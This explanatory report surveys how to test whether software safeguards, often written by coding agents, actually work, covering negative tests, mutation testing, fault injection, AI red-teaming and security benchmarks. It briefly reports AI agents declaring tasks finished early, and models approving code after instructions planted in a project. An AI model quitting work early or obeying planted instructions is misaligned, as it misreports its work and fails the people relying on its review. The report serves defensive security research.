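*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that AI agents should replace people in most code review. Monperrus thinks people who review AI-written code soon start approving it with little scrutiny, because the code looks right, the tests pass, and reading it closely takes more effort than they can spare. An agent can look at the whole project and its history for every change, and it doesn't get tired. He also cites research at Microsoft that found human reviews rarely catch deep errors in logic.

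Monperrus is probably right about the rubber stamp, but the evidence that agents would handle ineffective safeguards better is much weaker. He presents no new data and relies partly on a benchmark in which agents now solve more than 80% of real programming problems. That benchmark accepts a solution if it passes the project's tests, so a solution with an empty safeguard could pass if none of the tests tried a forbidden action.

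The public cases give some support to both sides. The AI agents that reviewed vinext passed its request filter despite the gaps in it, but cubic's AI agents later found one of those gaps. Cubic's agents may have succeeded because they were hunting for bugs rather than just deciding whether to approve a change. If so, the reviewer's task may matter more than whether the reviewer is a person or a model. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving people and AI agents the same mixture of working and ineffective safeguards to review.

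Monperrus accepts that a model may overlook the same mistakes in review that it makes when writing code. He recommends several independent reviewers, perhaps based on different models, and specialised models for security. This should help with mistakes peculiar to one model, but it would help less with a missing requirement. If nobody has written down that customers may see only their own invoices, a second model has to guess the rule as the first did, and so does a human reviewer from outside the company.

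He also acknowledges that an attacker could hide instructions in the code to make an AI reviewer approve it, a problem nobody has fully solved. He would still have people review high-risk changes and security-critical code in regulated systems. That would cover a bank's login check, but perhaps not a small online shop's.

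## How can a safeguard be tested for effect?

NIST's *SP 800-53A Rev. 5* (2022), a companion to NIST's catalogue of security controls, is the standard guide to checking safeguards in US federal systems. Assessors use it to determine whether a control was implemented correctly, operates as intended, and produces the desired outcome. These are separate requirements, and several of the failures described earlier differ in which one was not met.

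Apple's programmers implemented their signature check incorrectly. A website's login filter could be correct and still not operate as intended with vinext, which ignored it in some finished sites. At Sygnia's client, the expiring tokens, rate limits and logs worked, as far as anyone has reported, but didn't produce the desired outcome because the application gave tokens to the wrong people.

The outcome matters most but is the hardest to observe. A website that nobody has attacked has had no break-ins, whether or not its login page works. Assessors can read documents and interview staff, but NIST's *Test* entry describes a more direct method: exercising a control "under specified conditions to compare actual with expected behavior". For a safeguard, this means attempting what it is supposed to stop. According to NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), the guide's procedures are only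 a starting point for an organization's own plan, so somebody still has to choose what to attempt.

### Negative tests

In a negative test of a site that stores invoices, the tester signs in as one customer and requests another customer's invoice, which the site must refuse. The test exposes a check that the program never calls or that can't refuse. It can also expose a check that relies on the wrong information if the tester supplies that information, for example by making the browser falsely report that its user is an administrator.

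Every negative test needs a matching legitimate request that must succeed. Otherwise, a page that refuses everybody would pass. The two requests should be as similar as possible, with the same address and invoice but different customers. A refusal alone might only mean that the tester mistyped the address or the server was down. If the invoice's owner gets it and the other customer doesn't, the difference almost certainly comes from the check.

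In *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, Hill (2026) describes testing a program he had written to check whether published evidence supports the numbers in a claim. One of his testing tools counted every run that ended in an error as a correct refusal, including crashes, so a recorded refusal did not show that the program had rejected anything.

A test can also miss a fault because its data lack the case that would expose it. *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (2026) describes twelve checks that missed faults for this reason, even though "Every check does what its title says." Suppose a site must hide archived invoices from customers, but the test database contains none. A test that searches the results for archived invoices will pass whether or not the site hides them.

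### Covering every route

A good pair of tests on one route doesn't show whether the safeguard works on another. To find a safeguard that covers only some routes, testers need a list of all the routes and a way to confirm that each one passes through the check.

An AI agent that operates a computer can often do the same thing in several ways, such as with a command or a script. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) maps the routes from each entry point to a lasting change and marks the checkpoints along them. To test the checkpoints, a program removes them from the map and looks for any path that still connects an entry point to a lasting change. Any such path avoids the checkpoints. The researchers tested this program by introducing 24 faults, one at a time, including five missing routes and five added bypasses, and it rejected all 24.

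This method depends on an accurate map. According to the paper, the result doesn't show that the map matches an installed system, so each installation needs a separate review. In an application written by a coding agent, a forgotten route may be missing from both the documentation and the check, so it is safer to take the list of routes from the running program. Even that list can be incomplete. Visitors to Lovable's sites could query the database directly, a route that wouldn't appear in a list of the site's pages.

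Another way to compare routes is to send the same request through all of them. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) tests a policy that software can enforce at four different places between an AI agent and the outside world. Its test suite sends the same cases to each place and checks whether the decisions match. It also compares the details each place passes to the program that makes the decision, because several of the faults the researchers planted didn't change the decision. The program may still reach the right decision by luck when it receives the wrong details.

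### Switching the safeguard off

*An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models* (2025) explains the usual procedure for mutation testing. Engineers make many small changes to a program, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and run all the tests on each changed version, or "mutant". If a test fails, the tests have "killed" the mutant. If every test passes, the mutant "survives", which suggests a gap in the tests.

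The most informative change to make to a safeguard is to remove the refusal. If every test still passes, the tests wouldn't detect a coding agent disabling the safeguard. This shows a gap in the tests, but the safeguard itself may be working perfectly.

Hill tested his evidence checker by disabling, one at a time, the 112 places where it could refuse a submission. In 75 cases, or two thirds, every test still passed. The tests included 16 tampered submissions that Hill had made to prove that the program could refuse. On their own, these detected the loss of only 10 of the 112 refusals, and they could have detected at most 16.

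Fixing known flaws hardly helped. After Hill fixed four flaws he had found by hand, the tests detected the loss of 39 out of 119 refusals, compared with 37 out of 112 before, so the score stayed at 33%. When he tested the refusals themselves, it rose to 94%, and later to 100% in a larger version with 146 refusals. The size of this improvement isn't surprising, because he wrote tests for the same refusals that the score counts. The study is also one person's evaluation of his own program. But the result for the four fixes is useful to anyone who responds to each security report by fixing that flaw and adding a test for it.

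The program was still flawed despite its perfect score. An outside engineer showed that it would accept a link to a file elsewhere on the computer in place of the evidence itself, and Hill reproduced this in the same version that had scored 100%. Mutation testing can only remove refusals that exist, so it can't reveal a check that nobody wrote. One of Hill's own four flaws was also a missing check.

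Results also depend on who chooses the faults. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, the suite flagged every planted fault that could have changed anything, but those faults came from a list made for the suite's own self-test. The researchers then made 149 changes to the code at three of the four enforcement points, and the suite missed 73 of them (49%). Some of those 73 were "equivalent" mutants, which don't alter what the program does, so the real miss rate is below 49% by an unknown amount.

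### A worked example with 40 routes

Suppose a coding agent has written an online bookkeeping service with 40 routes, each of which shows or changes one customer's data. The service has 120 tests, all of which pass. In each test, a customer signs in and does something she is allowed to do.

An engineer copies the service and replaces its access check with one that always returns "allow". All 120 tests still pass, so they don't show whether the access check works, though they may be good tests of bookkeeping.

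The engineer restores the check and sends three requests to each route: one from the owner of the data, one from another customer, and one from a visitor who hasn't signed in.

| Who sends the request | Correct response | Routes that responded correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | Allow | 40 of 40 |
| Another customer | Refuse | 34 of 40 |
| A visitor who hasn't signed in | Refuse | 37 of 40 |

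The service refused 71 of the 80 forbidden requests and no legitimate ones, which gives a J of 0.89. But six routes let another customer in, three of those let anyone in, and an attacker needs only one. Perhaps the agent added the six routes in a later session and forgot the check.

A spot check could easily have missed them. If the engineer had signed in as another customer and tried five routes picked at random, the chance of missing all six open ones would have been

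34/40 × 33/39 × 32/38 × 31/37 × 30/36 = 0.42

or 42%.

After repairing the six routes, the engineer switches the check off again. All 80 negative tests should fail, because nothing is left to refuse the requests. If only 76 fail, something else must be refusing the other four requests, such as a rule in the database. The extra protection is welcome, but those four tests don't show whether the access check works on their routes.

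### Breaking the check on purpose

All the tests in the example ran while the service was healthy, so they couldn't show whether the check fails open. Engineers test for that with fault injection, in which they break something the check depends on and then attempt a forbidden action. They might shut down the password database, delay its reply until the login page times out, or send back a garbled reply. A safe login page refuses everyone during the fault, or at least everyone it can't identify.

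The application that Deng and colleagues found saving secrets unencrypted whenever encryption failed would not have passed this kind of test.

Small mistakes in the code around a safeguard often produce an error instead of a wrong decision. Of the 149 changes in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, 55 caused an error and no decision at an enforcement point, while 13 changed the decision. How a system handles a missing decision therefore matters a good deal, even if the policy is flawless.

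NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue that SP 800-53A accompanies, includes a control under which organizations verify that their security functions work. They can do this on command, on a schedule or when a system changes state, such as at startup, restart or shutdown. They choose who is alerted if the verification fails and whether the system should then shut down, restart or do something else. Startup is a sensible time to test, because an application might begin answering requests before its checks have loaded.

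Refusing everyone isn't always the right response to a fault. If a hospital's permission system breaks down at night, it may be better to let doctors open records, and to log what they read, than to lock them out. Fault injection shows what the system does during a fault, but somebody still has to decide whether that is acceptable.

### Harmless attacks on a live monitor

A safeguard that passes every test before release can stop working later. For example, if a supplier changes the format of a log, a detection rule that depends on the old format can stop firing. NIST's catalogue lets organizations require developers to provide a plan for monitoring whether controls stay effective, including what to do when one doesn't.

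The simplest way to test a monitor is to give it something harmless that it should report. SPARTA, a catalogue of security measures for spacecraft, reproduces NIST's version of this test for malicious code protection, in which organizations regularly introduce "known benign code" and verify that the system detects it and that the associated incident report follows. For antivirus software, the usual test input is the EICAR test file, a short piece of text that antivirus makers have agreed to treat as if it were a virus.

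The second part, checking the report, is easy to leave out. In the earlier example of a monitor that emails a former employee, the detection works and a dashboard might show the alert. The test will find that failure only if it continues until a person confirms that they received the alert, and none of the other tests described here would reveal it.

A related control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SI-4(9) Testing Of Monitoring Tools And Mechanisms*, covers the testing of intrusion monitors and lets each organization choose how often to run the test. The interval limits how long a broken monitor can go unnoticed. A monitor that breaks at a random moment is out of action for an average of three and a half days before the next test if tests are weekly, and six months if they are yearly.

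A harmless sample shows that the path from the event to the person works for that sample. It is little evidence that the thousands of other rules using the same path work. A team could generate one harmless event for every rule, but that is a lot of work, and some attacks are hard to imitate harmlessly.

Automation would make regular testing less work. *Testable Controls and Security Capabilities for Continuous Monitoring*, a NIST draft (Takamura and Licata, 2025), describes automated assessment as "desired but not easily achieved" because modern systems are large and complex. Its method compares a system's actual state with its desired state. A program that compares only settings can confirm that a login check is switched on but miss that the check accepts every password. To detect that, the program has to compare how the check behaves with how it should behave.

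### Running exploits against a working application

Researchers also use forbidden requests to compare AI models. In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had models write complete server applications and then attacked those applications. The benchmark has 28 kinds of application, including a login page, a shopping cart and an online calculator, each written in 14 frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks.

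Each application runs in a container, an isolated environment where an attack can't damage anything else. The benchmark first sends ordinary requests to check that the application does its job. It then runs exploits that security experts wrote for that kind of application and refined on AI-written and human-written examples. The exploits use only the addresses given in the task, so the same ones can be run whatever programming language the model used.

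For example, a lazy way to write the calculator is to run the visitor's text as code and return the result. The exploit sends a command instead of a sum, and if the server runs it, the application is insecure. Other exploits inspect what an application leaves behind, for instance by searching its database for badly stored passwords.

A successful exploit proves that an application is insecure, whereas a static analyser can raise a false alarm. A failed exploit doesn't prove that the application is secure, so Vero and colleagues treat their security scores as an upper bound. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) cites the benchmark's published results for Claude Opus 4.5, which is no longer a leading model. With the standard prompt, 86% of its applications worked, and 56% both worked and withstood every exploit. So about 35% of the working applications were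 vulnerable to at least one exploit.

That 35% isn't a rate of ineffective safeguards, because the benchmark treats a missing protection and a useless one alike for most of the 13 types of weakness it covers. Only a few of the 28 applications have an exploit aimed at permission checks that run but return the wrong result.

BaxBench also can't assess many of the safeguards that a model adds. Farinha gave Claude Opus 4.5 a list of security requirements and had it write the benchmark's 28 applications in one framework. Five of the programs contained code to lock an account after repeated failed logins, and 16 contained code to limit how heavily visitors could use the service. BaxBench tests neither measure, so a lockout that doesn't work would get the same score as one that does. Farinha found these measures by searching the code for signs of them, and he notes that this shows only that a measure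 is present, not that it works.

Some applications were too strict for the exploits to run. The login page in Farinha's study rejected any request that contained an extra field, and the benchmark's own login requests had one. One of the benchmark's security tests therefore couldn't sign in and ended without a result. Of the 28 applications written with the security requirements, 10 couldn't be fully assessed, compared with 5 written from the standard prompt. Farinha designed the requirements and the tool that delivers them, so he has an interest in blaming the benchmark, but the login example is convincing.

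The applications are also small, with 54 addresses across the 28 specifications and no more than five in any one. A model therefore has little chance to protect some addresses and forget others, as coding agents do in longer projects. None of the 13 weaknesses concerns whether an alert reaches anyone.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose a safeguard stops all of the 300 attacks in a test. Its failure rate might be zero, but it might also be small enough that 300 attempts weren't enough to reveal it. If each attack has a probability p of getting through, the chance that all n attacks fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

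(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a safeguard blocks every attack in a test, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3 divided by the number of attacks. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For 300 attacks, the limit is about 1%.

A 1% failure rate may be fine for a spam filter but would be unacceptable for a login page, because an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would get in about ten times. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.1% takes 3,000 test attacks with no successes.

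The rule holds only if the 300 attacks are independent and resemble the ones the safeguard will face, and both conditions are hard to meet. Software normally gives the same answer to the same request, so 300 copies of one attack amount to a single attempt. In the 40-route example, a tester could send 300 different forbidden requests to the 34 protected routes, and all would be refused. The 1% bound would be right for those routes, but the other six would still let through every request from another customer. Three hundred forged signatures sent to an iPhone over TLS 1.2 would also have failed in early 2014, but an attacker could have chosen an older version of the protocol. Attackers also adapt to what they find, and a fixed sample doesn't capture this.

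The rule is therefore more useful for filters and detection rules than for access checks. A filter has too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers have to use a sample. An application has a limited number of routes and user types, so a tester can often try every combination.

The rule of three is more reliable for false alarms than for missed attacks. Ordinary users don't change their behaviour to set off a detection rule, so a sample of past traffic is a fair guide to future traffic, at least until the network changes. The earlier estimate that Yamamoto and Katsurai's rules could have a true false-alarm rate of about 1% comes from the rule of three (3/281).

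### What the tests cost

Someone has to maintain the tests. In the 40-route example, each new route needs three more requests, and each change in permissions requires updating the expected answers. If nobody updates the tests, they will start to fail for harmless reasons, and a developer or a coding agent may delete them.

Mutation testing uses a lot of computing time because the whole test suite has to run again for every change. For a program with 112 refusals and tests that take five minutes, one round takes more than nine hours. An engineer then has to decide which of the changes that no test caught reveal real gaps in the tests.

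Tests, like safeguards, can stop working without any visible sign. Seven times during Hill's study, his own measuring tools reported success while measuring nothing, and one returned a perfect score. He had built four of the seven to detect this kind of failure. A sensible precaution is to plant a known fault before each run and check that the tool reports it.

A safeguard may pass demanding negative tests because it refuses too much. Under older NIST guidance, reproduced in OSA's *SI-03 Malicious Code Protection*, organizations should consider how false alarms from antivirus software could affect system availability. In a factory, a false alarm that quarantines a file could stop a machine. For industrial equipment, the guidance in CSF Tools' *SI-3* therefore suggests settings such as notifying staff instead of quarantining files. The software then monitors files rather than filtering them,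 so it protects the factory only if somebody reads the notifications.

Strict safeguards can interfere with ordinary use. In Farinha's experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 failed the functional tests on six applications when given the security requirements, although it had passed them without those requirements. In four of these cases, the code was stricter than the task required. One application required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used "pass1". Another would not start because the benchmark had given it a secret key of only 11 characters.

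Many security engineers would agree that the applications should reject "pass1", since it is a bad password. The owner has to decide what to allow before anyone can judge whether such a refusal is a false alarm or write the matching pairs of tests. One of the other two failures was clearly an error, because the check rejected every valid expression. It would still have passed every test if the tests had all been negative.

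## What does red-teaming add, and what does it leave unknown?

A planned test starts from a list of forbidden actions, usually written by someone who knows how the safeguard is meant to work. In red-teaming, people or AI systems act as attackers. They choose their own targets, adapt as they learn more, and can test the assumptions behind a safeguard as well as the safeguard itself.

Red-teaming helps most with safeguards that cover only some routes or decide on the wrong grounds. An attacker looks for routes that are missing from a tester's list. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026), which covers 46 flaws in six applications, notes that applications' own tests rarely cover the addresses, operations and user roles where access-control flaws occur. Planned tests can also repeat the designers' mistake. At Sygnia's client, such tests would presumably have accepted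 any request with an applicant's identifier as legitimate, and the flaw was found only when a language model looked for misplaced trust.

Red-teaming is less good at finding checks that fail open, because testers on a live system have to avoid causing an outage. Fault injection on a copy of the system is a better way to find them.

### What AI testers find

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest thing to a fair contest between AI and human testers. The researchers paid ten security professionals to look for ways into a university network of about 8,000 machines and gave several AI agents the same task. Their own system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model directs a team of agents, found nine valid flaws and came second overall. Some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 an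 hour for a professional.

The other agents did worse than most of the people, and some stopped early. OpenAI's Codex reported that it was done after less than 20 minutes. All of these agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so agents running on current models would probably do better.

Stopping early is a problem in searches of source code too. In *ABSENTIA*, Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) collected 30 publicly reported access-control flaws from 25 open-source web applications. Some flaws were missing checks, and others were checks that enforced the wrong rule. An AI agent that explored the code freely found 3 of the 30. It could take 200 steps but used 59 on average, and it usually ended by declaring itself finished.

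The same model found 19 when the researchers' system, ABSENTIA, directed it. ABSENTIA first maps an application's routes. An agent then works out what each route should guarantee and tries to describe a request that would break that guarantee. Two static analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, found none of the 30 flaws. ABSENTIA cost a median of $44 per run, ranging from $2 to $316 depending on the application. It only reads code and never attacks a running system, so it is closer to a thorough review than to red-teaming.

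Airbnb tested AI reviewers on past security flaws in its own code. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, report that the best model found 57% of 40 flaws when shown the code changes that introduced them. When the model had to search the code as it stood just before the repair, the best result was 69% of 49 flaws. With so few flaws, either figure could be off by about 15 percentage points. The 57% result also came after a round of adjustments to the model's instructions, which may have fitted them too closely to the test cases.

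Neither ABSENTIA's test nor Airbnb's includes flaws that nobody has found yet, so both may make the models look more thorough than they are.

In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, writes that AI analysers can notice when a comment describes one thing and the code does another. This ability is especially useful for finding ineffective safeguards, such as an "encrypt" function that doesn't encrypt, because their code doesn't match its description.

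### How many of their reports are false?

Eight of the ten professionals in the university test submitted no false reports. AI testers submit more of them, but estimates of how many vary greatly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes using the company's model Claude Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, and gives the results of human checks on the flaws the model rated as serious. Stenberg's team checked Mythos's reports on curl in May 2026. In November, the team checked reports from an Anthropic scanning service, as Stenberg describes in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

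| Tester | Reports checked | Share that held up |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, with several companies' models | 11 | 82% |
| ARTEMIS, with GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% |
| ABSENTIA | A sample | 51% according to an AI verifier; 42% according to a person, on a smaller sample |
| Mythos, on open-source projects | 1,752 | 91% |
| Mythos, on curl | 5 | 20% |
| Anthropic's scanning service, on curl | 45 | 11% |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a vulnerability. Of the 45 reports in the last row, curl's developers accepted 5 as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. So 41 of the 45, or 91%, pointed to a real problem, the same share as in Anthropic's own figures. Curl had also recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability.

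AI testers tend to overrate how serious a flaw is. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared how Claude and the software's maintainers rated the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also counted 245 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn and 202 that projects had fixed. He works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but he took these figures from Anthropic's public ledger.

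Somebody has to check all these reports, which can cost far more than producing them. ABSENTIA produced an average of 77 reports per application. If a professional charging $60 an hour spent 15 minutes on each, the checking would cost $1,155, about 26 times the median price of a run. Deng and colleagues, whose audit confirmed only about a tenth of its raw reports, left most of the sorting to AI. Anthropic says that people's capacity to check, report and fix flaws is now what limits progress.

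### The argument that a failed search proves little

*LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) argues that if a red team attacks a system for a month without success, the owner has learned little about whether the system is safe.

He claims that the flaws that matter most usually appear only after a long chain of unlikely conditions. A large program can run in too many ways to test them all. The defender's testers also have a fixed budget and must not damage anything, while a real attacker can concentrate on one target for as long as they like. So if the testers don't find a flaw, that is "pretty weak evidence of its absence", because they may never have reached the part of the program that contains it.

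Livshits also argues that code which withstands today's models may not withstand next year's, and that some attackers may already have private models better than the public ones. He calls this weak "forward security". He would rather prevent a model from writing insecure code than search for flaws afterwards.

Livshits reports no experiment of his own on these points, but other results support him. The ten professionals in the university test found 49 different flaws between them, and none found more than 13. Most of them noticed two of the flaws, but the majority of the rest appeared in only one or two people's reports. If the university had hired only one of them, it would have missed most of the flaws.

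Later testing can find many more flaws than earlier testing did. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic. That was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but anyone who concluded from the first search that few flaws remained would have been wrong.

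The argument is weaker for the simplest ineffective safeguards, such as a login page that accepts any password, because they fail under ordinary conditions. It fits better where a check fails open only during an outage, or where a coding agent has left one route out of several hundred unprotected.

### When a failed attack counts for something

Weak evidence is still evidence, and its strength depends mainly on how likely the tester was to find a flaw that existed. Let c be the chance, before the test, that an application has a certain flaw, and d the chance that the tester would find it. If the tester finds nothing, the chance that the flaw is there falls to

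c(1 − d) / (c(1 − d) + 1 − c)

The undirected agent in the study by Duarte and colleagues found 3 of 30 flaws, so d is 0.10. If the chance of a flaw starts at 50% (c = 0.5), that agent's failure to find one lowers the chance only to 47%. ABSENTIA found 19 of the 30, so its failure to find one lowers the chance to 27%. These figures assume that somebody has correctly dismissed all of the false reports. They also treat the 30 flaws as typical, though a flaw in another application could be harder to find.

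Repeating the search helps much less than the success rate of a single run suggests. Duarte and colleagues ran ABSENTIA five times on each of the eight smallest cases. A single run found the flaw 68% of the time on average. If each run had independently had that chance of success, all five would have missed a flaw only 0.3% of the time, but they missed two of the eight, or 25%. ABSENTIA tended to find a given flaw either every time or never, so after one failure, four more by the same tester add little information.

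Repeated, well-funded attempts that fail to break a safeguard can be good evidence that it works, but only under certain conditions. The testers should have shown that they can find this type of flaw, for example by finding some that the owner planted in a copy of the system. They should record which routes they tried, so that the owner can tell which ones withstood attack and which were never tested. Later attempts should use different people, models or methods. The testers also need at least as much time and access as a likely attacker would have, and a strong reason to succeed.

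Even then, the result applies only to the code as it was during the test, and to attackers no better than the testers.

Curl comes close to meeting these conditions, after years of automated testing, paid audits and AI scans. Mythos found no problems in curl's most heavily tested parts, such as the code that handles web addresses. But by November 2026 the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities across the whole program that year, some of them after the Mythos scan. Stenberg plans to keep scanning with Mythos and other models until they stop finding anything new.

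### Does a model share its own blind spots?

Many companies will have the same model write their code and attack it, because they already pay for that model. It may miss the same mistakes both times. Most research on this problem covers AI reviewers, which read and judge code or text, and much less covers AI attackers.

Part of the problem comes from the conversation in which a model reviews its work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models and found that they judged their own work more leniently in the conversation where they had produced it. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve a code change that followed malicious instructions planted in the project. The bias was much weaker when a model saw the same work in a new conversation. Just telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. Reviewing the work in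 a new session is therefore an easy improvement.

Using a different model can help further. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, then had AI models review them. Two reviews by Claude in new sessions together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

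But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. On the programs alone, Claude scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third company, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Song's logs also indicate that Claude planted the errors, so it is harder to tell what the experiment shows about mistakes a model makes naturally.

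Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a different model may help less than people expect. Suppose that two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of a set of false claims, and that the correlation between their errors is ρ. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Researchers tested 15 open models on factual claims and used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation between models was 0.36 within the same family and 0.26 across families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of classifier, the share was higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

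The formula also shows how much the models' accuracy matters. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, both will accept 9.8% of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Improving one model so that it accepts only 15%, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 8.1%. A more accurate tester from the same family can therefore be as useful as one from another family that is no more accurate than the original.

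In Airbnb's test, one model family was better at working out how an attacker could use a suspicious piece of code, while the other read more files and noticed problems that the first had overlooked. A company that can afford two testers therefore has a good reason to choose them from different families. None of these studies had a model attack a safeguard that it had written itself, so it is still unknown how much it matters in red-teaming if the tester comes from the same family as the model that wrote the safeguard.

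### The UK institute's five steps

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes a procedure for deciding whether evidence of this kind is good enough. The institute wrote it for companies that want to stop people from misusing AI models, but most of the steps would also work for evaluating a login check.

1. State the requirement. The developer turns a rule such as "users are not allowed to do this" into "safeguards must prevent users from doing this", and says which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes.
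2. List the safeguards, including any that keep the others working over time.
3. Gather evidence, for example from red-teaming, tests on fixed sets of data and automated attacks. Outsiders should either collect some of the evidence or assess what the developer has collected.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new attacks may defeat a safeguard that was strong enough at release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

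Writing down the assumptions gives a red team something to question. If Sygnia's client had written "only the applicant knows the identifier", somebody might have asked whether that was true. Regular reassessment partly addresses Livshits's point about next year's attackers, but it can't help against a private model that the testers don't have.

In the last step, the developer judges its own safeguards, and if it has a release date, it has a reason to find the evidence sufficient. The institute therefore recommends asking outsiders to criticize the written justification, and sees value in publishing it, with sensitive details removed if necessary. It provides an example justification in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*.

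## What makes AI-written safeguards work more often?

Someone who wants a coding agent to write a working login check can change the prompt, the model or the agent's environment. In experiments so far, a few words in the prompt cut some kinds of flaw by more than half, while a stronger model or a request to double-check changed very little. No remedy removed the flaws altogether.

### Replaying 70 old mistakes

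The best comparison of remedies is the current version of the replay experiment by Deng and colleagues, described earlier. The researchers replayed 70 vulnerabilities three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The baseline was GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI's middle model of that generation, with a short prompt that a non-expert might write. Each other condition changed one thing. No prompt mentioned the flaw the researchers were looking for.

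The last column of the table is this reference's own calculation. It covers the 31 vulnerabilities from forgotten obligations, incomplete change propagation and demo-oriented design, three failure modes that often leave something that looks like a safeguard.

| Condition | Flaw returned, all 70 | Flaw returned, the 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asks for production-ready code | 11.0% | 9.7% |
| Security-hardening skill | 11.9% | 12.9% |
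| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 22.9% | 19.4% |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% | 21.5% |
| Baseline | 25.7% | 24.7% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% | 23.7% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Detailed technical prompt | 45.7% | 46.2% |

The request for production-ready code and the security-hardening skill (a set of instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of work) each cut the rate by more than half. The request probably helps because it makes clear that the application isn't a demo. The skill made no difference to forgotten obligations, which returned in 6 of 21 runs with or without it.

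The middle model did much better than the weakest, but the strongest did no better than the middle one. Asking the agent to review its changes prevented the flaw in only 4 more runs out of 210, which could easily be chance. In 22% of the combinations of vulnerability and condition, three identical runs did not all give the same result.

The experiment measured whether the flaw came back, not whether the new feature worked, so it can't show how often the safer prompts led to broken features. The researchers also left out hallucinated safeguards because these are hard to reproduce, so we don't know whether a better prompt would stop an agent from calling an encryption function that doesn't exist.

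### Why a detailed prompt can hurt

The flaw came back most often, in nearly half of the runs, when the prompt gave detailed technical instructions. After reading the agents' records, Deng and colleagues concluded that the agents had followed these instructions more literally and used less of their own judgement about security.

This makes sense if an agent treats a long list of requirements as complete. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* describes similar behaviour in the model Kimi-K3, which tended to build only what the specification spelled out. But the researchers deliberately left out a requirement that a security-minded professional would probably have included. The result is a warning against prompts that are detailed about everything except security, but it is weak evidence about detailed prompts in general. Deng and colleagues advise users not to supply technical details they don't fully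 understand.

### How specific should the advice be?

Adding one sentence about security to the instructions can make AI-written code secure much more often. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* has 450 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, and its standard instructions never mention security. When the researchers added a sentence asking for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities", the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models gained about 16 percentage points each, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1. The programs worked about as often as before.

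Most of the programs still failed. The reminder helped least where the model had to work out which data to withhold or which addresses the program should refuse to contact. Those decisions depend on what the particular application should allow, which a general request for security doesn't specify.

A general request for security may also lead an agent to add generic protections. *SecureVibe* (2026) found that agents whose code was insecure had sometimes added generic measures that didn't address the actual vulnerability. Those measures might well reassure a reviewer.

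*PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) tested how specific advice has to be. Three coding agents, all running on the model Qwen3.6, wrote small Python programs with different kinds of advice.

| Guidance | Programs that worked but were vulnerable |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| One-line security reminder | 25.3% |
| All 218 of OWASP's secure coding principles | 24.2% |
| Only the relevant principles | 23.3% |
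| The relevant principle, restated for that class of code | 16.7% |
| Guidance written for the task itself | 6.9% |

Only the last two kinds made a difference large enough to rule out chance. OWASP's principles covered most of the vulnerabilities, but they were too general for the agents to apply. Guidance for a single task works best, but its writer has to know in advance what will go wrong. The reminder did much less here than in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, perhaps because the model and the tasks were different.

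### Giving the agent a list of requirements

Farinha tried something between a general reminder and advice written for one task. He wrote a manual of short security requirements, such as "general validation of external input", without example code. A program picks out the requirements that seem to fit the task and gives them to the model before it writes any code.

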